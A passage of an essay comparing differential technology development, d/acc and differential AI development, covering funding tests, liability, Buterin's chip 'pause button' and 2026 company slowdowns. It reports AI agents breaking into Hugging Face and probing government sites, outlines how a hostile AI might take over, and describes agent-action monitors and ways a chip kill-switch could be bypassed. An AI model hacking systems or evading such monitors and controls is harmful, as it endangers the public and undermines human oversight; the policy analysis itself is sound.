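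Inspection may be more practical. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to employees' access. These evaluators would resemble the supervisors in MacAskill's proposal, except that Anthropic has volunteered to admit them and no international project has appointed them.

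Governments could also leave the capability in place and regulate how companies use it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends four safeguards for when AI does much of the work of developing AI. Companies should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks, and maintain strong information security. Regulators could require these measures without separating AI research from other programming. The measures would make automated research easier to supervise but would do little to slow it.

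Anthropic already checks its agents' actions before the agents carry them out. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or at least 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed around 50 of the most serious to people. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything dangerous or that the monitor missed some dangerous actions, and the figures alone don't show which.

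Anthropic also measured the share of its computing that went to safety work, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want companies to increase. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing for all AI R&D and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven R&D. Raising the 12% to 24% would double the computing for automated safety work and cut the computing for other AI-driven R&D by about 14%. A company could do this without defining which capabilities are too dangerous to build. It would still have to decide what counts as safety work, and if it counted anything that improved a model's score on MT-Bench, much of the extra computing could go to making the model more capable.

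## What each framework would speed up, tested on the same cases

DTD is the general principle, and the other two frameworks adapt it. Buterin adds a condition about power, so a technology that prevents attacks can still fail his test if it strengthens a central authority. MacAskill considers only AI, but he has a wider idea of what counts as protective. He includes forecasting, negotiation and ethical deliberation because they help people make decisions while AI is changing the world quickly, even though they do not block attacks or cure diseases.

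| | DTD | d/acc | Differential AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of choice | A technology, or two technologies whose order matters | A tool, together with who controls it | An AI capability, application or training run |
| Test for inclusion | Does it reduce hazards, especially those from other technologies? | Does it help defenders without giving central authorities more power? | Does it help society handle the risks of AI? |
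| Stance on delay | Delay dangerous technologies | Mostly build defences; accept legal liability and, if that is too weak, a temporary cut in AI computing | Restrict a few dangerous capabilities and permit the rest |
| Favoured actor | Policymakers and research funders | Developers and open-source communities | Governments, through an international project, and the companies they pay |
| Main tools | Research funding, regulation, imperfect bans | Open designs, cryptography, funding for public goods | Limits on large training runs, grants, prizes, advance market commitments |

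The def/acc programmes share Buterin's preference for building but mostly leave out his condition about power, and they favour start-ups that can attract private investors.

### Seven cases

The next table applies the three frameworks' tests to the same cases. Where a framework's proponents have not discussed a case, the verdict is an inference from their test.

| Case | DTD | d/acc | Differential AI development |
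|---|---|---|---|
| Far-UVC air disinfection | Speed up | Speed up | Outside its scope |
| Open-source vaccines | Speed up | Speed up, partly because they are open | Outside its scope |
| Mass surveillance | Disputed; Bostrom wanted it in 2002 | Reject | Unclear; probably permit |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Disputed | Speed up if open and secure | Mostly outside its scope |
| AI for forecasting | Speed up | Speed up if widely available | Encourage |
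| AI for cancer screening | Beneficial, but a low priority | Speed up, to help people thrive | Permit |
| AI alignment research | Speed up, unless it hastens the danger | Speed up if it does not put one group in charge | Encourage, unless it requires automating AI R&D |

Far-UVC lamps are the easiest case. They protect everyone in a room from airborne disease, and an attacker would gain little from them. In a 2024 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin said that every room should eventually have air filters or ultraviolet disinfection. He thinks such measures would take no coercion and at most about $5 billion of government money. MacAskill's test doesn't apply to lamps because they aren't an AI capability, so a funder choosing between lamps and a forecasting system would need one of the broader frameworks.

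Supporters of DTD and d/acc both want faster vaccines, but they have different reasons to care about openness. Under DTD, a public recipe matters only if it gets vaccines to people sooner or to more of them. Under d/acc, Buterin makes openness one of the criteria. In *My techno-optimism*, he wants people around the world to have a vaccine or similar protection, which could be a nasal spray, within a month of the start of a pandemic, using a design that local factories can make and outsiders can check.

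But openness and speed may conflict. Nielsen observes that the makers of covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. If larger profits would bring the next vaccine forward by a year, a supporter of DTD should accept them, even if the recipe stays secret. Someone who also insists on openness has to reward the inventors in another way.

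The sharpest disagreement is over mass surveillance. In 2002, Bostrom included it among the technologies to speed up, partly because it would make necessary regulations easier to enforce. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He has suggested that people might design a provably beneficial form, but he calls this speculative. Buterin rejects mass surveillance because he fears that AI-powered surveillance would leave a government's opponents nowhere to hide.

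Suppose surveillance halves the yearly chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1% but adds a 0.5% yearly chance of permanent dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk falls from 2% to about 1.5%. Surveillance then passes a test based only on total risk, and would fail only if it added more than about a 1% chance of dictatorship. Bostrom's definition of existential risk can include such a dictatorship, so he and Nielsen may disagree only about the numbers. Buterin's condition rules out the policy without this calculation. He would also distrust any low estimate of the added risk, since he thinks the danger often comes from the central authority.

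He does support some monitoring. In *d/acc*, he imagines people detecting outbreaks through wastewater, air sensors and public posts on social media, with cryptography to protect the sensor data. Unlike a "freedom tag", these systems are meant to detect a virus rather than monitor a particular person. MacAskill's note does not discuss surveillance. A large model for recognising faces would probably fall outside his restrictions because it does not automate AI research, even though he worries about AI concentrating power. Officials could restrict it only by treating surveillance itself as a potentially catastrophic technology.

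People who otherwise agree about DTD disagree about brain-computer interfaces. Nielsen has heard people call them "obviously" protective because they could strengthen human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with AI. Others consider them obviously dangerous because companies or governments could use them to influence or even dominate individuals. Buterin adds that they could let people share their thoughts and intentions in much more detail, which he counts as a form of information defence. But a device that conveys intentions more fully could also expose those a person wants to hide.

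Buterin acknowledges that these devices would read from and write to people's minds, and he wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead their development. Nielsen doubts that open source would spread power very far. His web browser is open source, but in practice he has to use it as it is, because changing it would require skill and time that few people have. A superintelligent AI might rewrite the software on request, but Nielsen expects this to help only a little, because describing exactly what you want is itself a difficult skill.

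Even if users change nothing, independent experts can check an open design for hidden spying, and a rival can offer a version without it. This makes Buterin's condition useful, but most people would still depend on a small group of experts to tell them what the device in their head was doing.

The frameworks agree most closely on AI for forecasting. Better forecasts pass the DTD test because they would help people prepare for many hazards. Buterin supports prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices indicate how likely each outcome is. He notes that few people trade on obscure questions, and *My techno-optimism* proposes having AIs trade on them.

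Buterin and MacAskill could still disagree about who should have the forecasts. A secret system that advised one country's ministers would pass MacAskill's test but would fit poorly with d/acc. MacAskill moves closer to d/acc by arguing that some capabilities are worth sharing with a rival. The United States and a rival could both gain if each had AI that could find mutually beneficial treaties. The benefit of sharing forecasting is less certain, because a government that could predict when its neighbour would be weakest might use the forecast to plan an attack.

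The frameworks differ on funding AI for cancer screening. MacAskill would merely permit it, and it would be a low priority under DTD because it does little to reduce the hazards of other technologies. Buterin would probably want to speed it up, since he now wants technology to help people thrive as well as survive. He would presumably prefer a program that any clinic could run to one that worked only on a single company's servers.

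*Alignment research* tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nielsen counts successful alignment work as DTD, but he and many others argue that some of it has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and attracts more investment. AI companies often say they have to build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen thinks they are right about the usual version of the problem, but he expects their work to also produce much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

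He calls this the *stability problem*. Aligning one system does not align the systems that an enemy builds, and within a few years small teams can often outperform today's leading AI. Buterin has a similar concern about power. He wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", so an AI that perfectly obeyed one company would not satisfy him. In *d/acc*, he suggests preparing for the main ways a hostile AI might take over. Even if alignment research failed, cyber defence would help against an AI that hacked computers, biological defence against one that released a plague, and information defence against one that tried to manipulate people.

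MacAskill's note does not mention alignment research by name, but he would presumably encourage it because it clearly helps society handle the risks of AI. However, an AI doing this research might need the same abilities that he wants to restrict.

### Nielsen's objection

Nielsen argues that the difficulty extends well beyond brain-computer interfaces and surveillance, because people often cannot tell from the technology itself whether it is defensive.

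Nielsen gives the example of a *second-strike capability*, nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. These weapons seem offensive because they could devastate a country, but they also seem defensive because their purpose is to discourage anyone from using nuclear weapons. He thinks whether they count as defensive may depend on the government's institutions, its doctrine on when to use force, its relations with other countries and how easily it could use them to strike first. Calling the weapons defensive is therefore partly a prediction about how a government will behave.

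The dispute over Reagan's missile shield had a similar cause. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 95% of incoming warheads. If the other country launches everything in a surprise attack, 50 warheads get through. If the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 90% of its opponent's warheads on the ground, 100 remain for retaliation, and 5 get through. The shield therefore protects its owner best if the owner strikes first. Even if the owner never intends to do so, the opponent cannot be sure of that and might build more missiles in response.

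Whether a vaccine counts as protective can depend on who controls it. A government could deny a vaccine to a group it wanted to harm, or vaccinate its own people before releasing a disease. Nielsen mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox, relying on their own immunity. He still considers vaccines clearly protective on balance. Publishing vaccine designs would make it harder to withhold vaccines from anyone, but a government planning an attack would be unlikely to publish its own.

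With geoengineering, it also matters who bears the side effects. Many people see it as a way to limit the damage from climate change, but Bostrom warned against forms that one person could use alone. Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the upper atmosphere, has identified a risk that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon, which could threaten the food supply of a large part of the world's population. A country might cool its own summers and cause a drought elsewhere. The same equipment would be less worrying if it worked only with the agreement of the countries it affected.

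Judgments about what to speed up also change over time. The Mohists of ancient China helped cities build better walls, which reduced the harm from invasions until attackers developed better siege technology. Buterin told Wiblin that people might start working on weapons because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that something completely different is happening in Gaza. Expert opinion has probably also changed on Bostrom's 2002 advice to speed up superintelligence.

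Nielsen suggests that "whose interest is this in?" is often a clearer question than whether something is defensive. It at least makes people consider who will own a technology and how they will use it. But he admits it can be hard to answer, because people who spread misinformation often believe they are helping. The question is also a poor guide to accidents. The Australian researchers who made the lethal mousepox virus were working on pest control and had no wish to harm anyone.

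### How far Buterin's reply works

Buterin replies that unclear cases do not defeat a principle. High taxes might reduce people's freedom by taking their money, or increase it by protecting them from poverty, yet people still find the word "freedom" useful. In *My techno-optimism*, he says the same of equality and the rule of law, and he sees difficult cases as a chance to understand the principle better. He also accepts that a technology may play different roles over different periods.

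This answers the claim that "defensive" has no meaning. Disagreement about whether missile shields are defensive is no reason to doubt that air filters are. Buterin's condition about power also answers part of Nielsen's objection, because the test then includes who controls the technology. Under that condition, a vaccine that anyone can produce is a different case from one that a single government controls.

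Calling a technology a borderline case is less helpful to a funder, who eventually has to say yes or no. Suppose a brain-computer interface would lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points if people mostly used it to improve their own judgement, and raise it by 0.3 points if companies or governments mostly used it to control them. It would reduce risk overall only if the good outcome were more than 60% likely, since 0.2 × 0.6 equals 0.3 × 0.4. An assessor who put that probability at 50% and another who put it at 70% could both call the device borderline, but only the second should fund it.

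The disputed cases are also too important to treat as minor exceptions, because they include superintelligence, surveillance and some alignment research, which could have much larger effects than most of the clear cases. The comparison with freedom also leaves out that societies can handle disagreements about freedom by reversing decisions, as when a legislature repeals a bad tax. A funder cannot withdraw a discovery once other laboratories know about it.

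Nielsen understands the temptation to give up on long-range judgements and respond only to problems that are imminent or well understood. This would avoid many mistakes but leave out defences that take a long time to prepare, such as air filters in buildings.

### What a funder could do instead

A funder can support air disinfection now and apply more demanding checks to disputed projects, without having to settle every difficult case. Nielsen recommends regularly re-evaluating whether a line of work still counts as DTD and seeking independent opinions from varied sources. He also suggests prediction markets and more thorough historical surveys of which technologies had surprising effects.

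Regular reviews work best when the money arrives in stages. A funder might pay for a brain-computer interface that helps paralysed patients type, then review the project before paying for a version that sends signals into the brain. The funder should decide in advance what would stop the next payment, such as a failed security test. Otherwise, people who have spent years and millions on the project can easily explain away bad news.

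The assessors should not work for the funder or the applicant. They should give their reasons, because a vote count alone would hide useful information. Nielsen found that people who thought a technology was unambiguous often disagreed about which side it was on. The panel should also include people from outside the technology industry, who may be less likely to assume that more technology is the answer.

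The voting rule matters too. Suppose each of three assessors independently has a 20% chance of overlooking a serious danger and a 20% chance of objecting to a safe project.

| Rule | Dangerous projects approved | Safe projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 51% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10% | 90% |

Requiring everyone's approval makes sense for research that could reveal how to make a pathogen deadlier, because nobody could undo the result. For projects like a cheap air sensor, the same rule would reject too many good ones for very little extra safety. The figures also depend on the assessors making independent mistakes. Three engineers with the same training could easily overlook the same danger, and a third opinion would then add little.

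Forecasts can make the assessors' disagreements more specific. In a prediction market, traders could bet on whether independent testers will break into a device within a year, or whether another laboratory will copy a method within two. A market on whether a technology will cause human extinction would not be useful, because anyone who bet on extinction could never collect their winnings. The funder could repeat the short-term questions before each payment and record whose answers were accurate. Few people would trade on such obscure questions, so a funder might have to pay forecasters to answer them.

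Historical surveys would help show which kinds of prediction to trust. A funder could look up what experts expected from a group of technologies when they were new and compare it with what happened twenty years later. The survey should include technologies that caused no trouble, because a list of only CFCs, asbestos and leaded petrol would make new inventions in general look dangerous.

A funder can also change a project instead of just accepting or rejecting it. For brain-computer interfaces, Nielsen would ask who owns the technology, how centralised and secure it is, whether open-source versions exist and whether one failure could affect everyone. He would also ask whether it will increase inequality and how far companies or governments could use it to influence people's thinking. Developers may be able to change the answers cheaply at the design stage, for instance by processing brain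 signals on the device itself so that no company needs to store them centrally.

In the earlier calculation, raising the chance of good use from 50% to 70% would turn a harmful project into a useful one. Design conditions might achieve this, but only if they last. A start-up that promises to protect its users can run out of money and sell itself to a company with other plans. The grant contract should therefore bind future owners, and the funder should keep enough money and legal expertise to enforce it.

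## Whether dangerous work must also be slowed

A funder who rejects a dangerous project cannot stop others from funding it. Supporters of the three frameworks disagree about whether governments and companies should also slow such work. Bostrom's definition of DTD includes delaying dangerous technologies, so someone who only builds defences follows half of it. MacAskill would restrict large training runs with dangerous aims and leave most others alone. Buterin's 2023 essay asked for almost no delay. In *d/acc*, he admits that that essay made only "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

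### Arguments over slowing AI

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI is losing the good it would have done in the meantime. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes this seriously even though he wants AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

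Rivals may also keep going. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its lead. Even if every company promises to stop, Buterin's worry about cheating still applies.

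An authority strong enough to prevent cheating could itself be dangerous. Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also argues that established companies, with their many lawyers, would write the rules and shut out competitors. This second complaint is weaker against Amodei's plan, which would exempt smaller companies, but it could still apply to a newcomer that caught up with the leaders.

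The main argument for slowing dangerous work is that there may not be enough time to build the defences. Buterin says his critics in AI safety accept that d/acc would be a good plan if powerful AI were fifty years away, but think AGI could be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. On that timetable, superintelligence would arrive around 2031, eleven years before the imaginary pandemic Buterin uses to show d/acc working. Cleaner air and better vaccines would still help, but most buildings would not yet have air filters.

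### Buterin's answer: liability first

Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay. In January 2025 he asked what regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where the risk from AI is high and superintelligence may be five years away.

Buterin had two general worries about regulation. The first was that legislators design rules around current technology. SB-1047, a proposed Californian law, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin did not share the common fear that the bill threatened open-source AI, but he thought its cost threshold was already becoming outdated. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, and other developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. His second worry was that governments usually exempt their own militaries,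 which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

Legal liability avoids the first problem because a court can award damages no matter what kind of AI caused the harm. Buterin considers four groups that might have to pay.

| Who pays | What this would encourage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users, who decide what the AI does | Tools that keep following a person's instructions | Many users are anonymous or could not pay for a catastrophe |
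| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | Checks on how customers use it | People can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, without a deployer |
| Developers, who build the AI | Safer models | Other people can fine-tune a published model to do what its developer prevented |
| Owners of equipment that an AI takes over | Better security for computers and laboratories | Victims of a break-in would have to pay for the damage |

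Buterin would place liability on users first. Users would then want AI that checks in with them regularly, since they would have to pay if it did something they never intended. He compares such AI to a mechanical suit for the mind rather than a new, self-sustaining form of life. User liability also gives companies less reason to keep their models secret or spy on their customers. Some object that users are too poor to pay damages. He replies that the average customer of an AI developer is large enough to sue, so developers would have to offer products that don't expose their customers to huge claims. He still accepts that somebody with more money needs a reason to be careful, so he would also hold deployers and developers liable.

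He also suggests a general principle that he compares to a tax on control. Developers could either build things they do not control, or keep control and use perhaps 20% of it for purposes that society chooses. This suits d/acc, but it would give companies a reason to publish models to escape their duties, and nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

Holding the fourth group liable is his most unusual proposal. If an AI hacked into a laboratory's machines and used them to make a pathogen, the laboratory would share the liability. Every owner of important equipment would then have a reason to protect it, including against an AI whose developer no court could reach.

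However, liability works poorly when the harm is larger than the owner's wealth. A laboratory might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a break-in that causes $500 million of damage. Its expected bill would be $500,000 a year, so it should be willing to spend $200,000 a year on security that halves the risk. But if the laboratory is worth only $20 million, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year and the same security would save it only $10,000. Compulsory insurance could restore much of the incentive, because the insurer would want the laboratory to be secure. Neither liability nor insurance would work for an existential catastrophe, because no insurer could cover the loss and no court would be left to award damages.

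### A pause button for AI chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Other people had already proposed registering AI hardware and verifying where it is. His more advanced version would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers fit industrial-scale AI hardware with a secure chip that lets it run only if it keeps receiving permission.
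2. Every week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature, a code that only that body can produce but anyone can check. At least one of the bodies has no military ties.
3. Each machine goes online, collects all three signatures and runs for another week.
4. In an emergency, at least one body withholds its signature, and the machines stop when their current permission runs out.

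The three signatures would not name a particular machine, so they would unlock every machine or none, and officials could not shut down one company while letting another continue. The machines could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would make it harder to pass them secretly to a favoured user. Buterin thinks this is better than ordering companies to switch off their computers, because governments could gradually add exemptions to such an order, starting with their armed forces.

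He also prefers this design because it would burden developers little until somebody used it, and because random inspections could check that the secure chips were in place. Computing power has mattered in every generation of AI so far, so the switch should become outdated more slowly than a limit on training costs. He aims for a cut of 90 to 99%, not 100%, because he would leave out consumer devices. He expects people to strongly resist extending the scheme to laptops, since connecting every week would be a nuisance.

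Enforcement is harder than this description suggests. Governments that own the machines would have years to look for a way around the secure chip, and a country could build its own hardware without one. Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about and can enter. Buterin's design makes it difficult to grant an exemption openly, but a determined military might bypass the controls without one.

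Machines that already exist would not have the switch. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new machine had the switch, the old machines would still make up an eighth of the total after three years, so the switch could not achieve a 90% cut until the fourth year. If only five years were left, governments would have to agree on the scheme almost immediately.

Requiring all three signatures also lets any one body stop almost everything. If each body had a 0.1% chance of missing its deadline in a given week, there would be a 14% chance of an accidental shutdown each year. A short grace period would prevent most of these accidents, but a government could still pressure one of the bodies and threaten the world's economy with a shutdown. The all-or-nothing rule limits what that government could gain, because its own machines would stop too.

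Under the same rule, the pause would stop a hospital's cancer-screening service and a program searching for software flaws along with the most dangerous training run. MacAskill's restrictions are meant to keep useful applications available, whereas Buterin's switch could remove much of the AI that people might use to prepare their defences.

Buterin concedes that both liability and the pause have flaws and are only temporary. He thinks that anything a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably be able to do in five years. The pause is useful only if people build something more lasting before then.

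Buterin repeated the idea on 17 December 2025, after US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. According to Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025), he thought it more useful to prepare a button that could later cut computing by 90 to 99% than to slow down immediately. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reports that he also wanted policymakers to distinguish the largest computing clusters from consumer hardware.

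### How long a delay is worth having

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes *state risks* from *step risks*. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as people remain vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting adds to the state risk, but it can reduce the step risk if people use the time to prepare.

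McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tries to compare the risk that delaying AI would remove with the risk it would add. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. For the added risk, he uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which total about 0.003% a year. On these estimates, a year's delay would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added.

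If those were the only other dangers, McAleese thinks humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk. But he estimates that researchers would finish the work in about fifty years, after which there would be no reason to wait.

Other new technologies add much more risk. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-made dangers another 1 in 30, and a group of other human-made dangers 1 in 50. McAleese combines these into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.08% a year, still well below the one percentage point by which McAleese expects a year of research to reduce the risk. But these dangers may not arrive evenly, and an aligned superintelligence could help people survive them. McAleese therefore sees an advantage in DTD, because slowing all the dangerous technologies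 together would give people more time to work on AI without exposing them to the other dangers first.

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the year's preparation removes more risk than the wait adds. The table illustrates this with an assumed step risk that starts at 50% and halves every ten years, so early research removes the most risk. The last two columns show the total chance of catastrophe, including the risk from waiting, for two levels of yearly risk.

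| Delay | Step risk when AI arrives | Total if waiting adds 0.08% a year | Total if waiting adds 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 25% | 25.6% | 38.7% |
| 20 years | 12.5% | 13.9% | 41.6% |
| 50 years | 1.6% | 5.4% | 64.2% |
| 100 years | 0.05% | 7.7% | 86.7% |

The best delay is about 54 years at the lower yearly risk but only 11 or 12 at the higher one, where waiting 50 years is worse than not waiting at all. These numbers are all guesses, including McAleese's, but the best delay is clearly shorter when the world is already dangerous. If a pause begins after criminals have powerful AI for hacking, people would be exposed to attacks for as long as it lasts, so starting a pause earlier may matter as much as making it longer.

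Under the same assumptions, a two-year pause would lower the step risk only from 50% to 43.5%. Buterin expects much more from a short pause because he thinks a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. If each year of emergency work were worth even ten ordinary years, two years would lower the step risk to 12.5%. If nobody did the work, the step risk would stay at 50% and the delay would only add to the total risk.

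McAleese also warns of a *hardware overhang*, an abundance of cheap, powerful computers that makes it easier for many groups to build dangerous AI. If factories kept doubling the world's AI computing capacity every year during a two-year shutdown, that capacity would be four times as large by the end. Buterin's switch would therefore work better if chip production slowed as well.

### Pauses by companies in 2026

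AI companies held back some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until late August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company paused training again in September and said it would resume once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Both pauses were reactions to particular failures. The second did not keep OpenAI from releasing a newer system within about ten weeks, since by early December thezvi described its GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

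In September, Amodei argued more generally that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his reasons: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had worried him. He feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

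On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable AI for 14 days after training it. Safety work is exempt, so this is a small example of differential AI development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, that more than 100 others would follow, and that the company had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei calls these measures experiments, and he has not promised to keep them.

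Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, they did not see the original date and will not see the day when training begins. Anthropic's October prospectus for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes that the schedule did change. But Anthropic released other models on schedule, including two on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay may have slowed the company's progress on its next model without greatly reducing its sales.

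The 14-day wait is also very short, as Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes for the sake of argument that AI is six generations away from a critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would have doubled their speed, working without it for 14 days would set them back only a week.

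Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days and lets a regulator extend the wait. Over six generations, the waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he asked for in September, though the real delay would again be shorter. A voluntary experiment by one company cannot provide that much time.

OpenAI has followed Anthropic in agreeing to admit outside evaluators in at least some form. Amodei hopes to spread such practices through a "race to the top", in which competitors copy whatever attracts recruits and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence and encourages others to do the same. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up months of progress, so it is a poor test of whether companies would also copy a delay. Meanwhile,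 Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

### What governments would have to do

Amodei accepts that voluntary restraint is not enough, because one company that refused could endanger everyone. Besides the waiting period, he wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing but has not proposed thresholds. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

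Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports several objections. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so official approval could give companies an excuse to continue. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He says the only federal bill it had backed would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block models. As an easy test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it.

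Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he concludes that a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

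Neither government welcomed Amodei's September proposal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Donald Trump refused to slow down and said that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. China had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Buterin dislikes this approach because it means trusting one side and not the other. He would rather limit everyone equally, but his switch would require rival powers to agree on who holds the signatures.

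These refusals came from only two governments in one autumn, and a serious accident or a change of leadership could alter either position, so they do not prove that an agreement is impossible. But companies cannot make the agreement themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between them would be legally difficult without government support.

In the US Congress, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Before the bill appeared, few leading Democrats wanted to go that far. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office promoted her bill against data centres but would not comment on halting AI development. Representative Ro Khanna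 supported a pause on data centre construction in only three states.

### Slowing AI by blocking data centres

Opposition to data centres has been much easier to organise. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium in March, and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, presented it as a way to protect humanity. Most voters have more local reasons. The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun* reports that on 3 November, voters in ten states opposed data centres in all but one of 41 local measures. It attributes the backlash to electricity bills, water shortages, pollution and deals that officials made without consulting residents.

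Five days later, Buterin defended this movement. The year before, he had preferred a pause button to an immediate slowdown, but he now wrote that slowing the growth of the largest data centres "seems quite net good". Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, summarises his three reasons. The delay would be short because better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years, or sooner, what larger ones could do in two. People could use the time to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Scientific research would lose much less than a year for each year that AI was delayed, because many other things also limit its pace.

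The last point weakens the argument from lost benefits. Suppose a medicine needs four years of laboratory work, which a new AI system would cut to two. If the system arrives a year late, researchers can finish a quarter of the work while they wait and do the rest in another eighteen months. They finish after two and a half years, six months later than if they had had the AI from the start. If the medicine then spends years in trials that AI cannot shorten, patients still get it only six months later.

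His first point implies that a slowdown would have limited benefits as well as limited drawbacks. If algorithmic progress offsets the slowdown within two years, the defences have to be ready by then. Local bans may not provide even that much time, because a company that loses a site in Ohio can look for one in another state or abroad. The Straits Times expects construction to continue, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

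## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

A delay is useful only if defenders gain more from the extra time than attackers do. Faster research raises the same question, since an advance in biology can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) gives a reason to expect defenders to gain more. New technologies are expensive at first and then become cheaper, so large organisations can use them years before small ones. Most people do not want to cause mass death, so the groups that do tend to be small, and defenders therefore usually get the newest tools first.

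Clancy supports this with historical examples. At its peak, the atomic bomb project employed about one in every thousand American workers, and only governments have ever built nuclear weapons. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech, which developed the mRNA covid vaccines, each employ thousands of people. A vaccine company can also advertise for scientists, raise money openly and ask outside experts to check its work, whereas someone planning a pandemic has to avoid attention.

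### What a lag is worth

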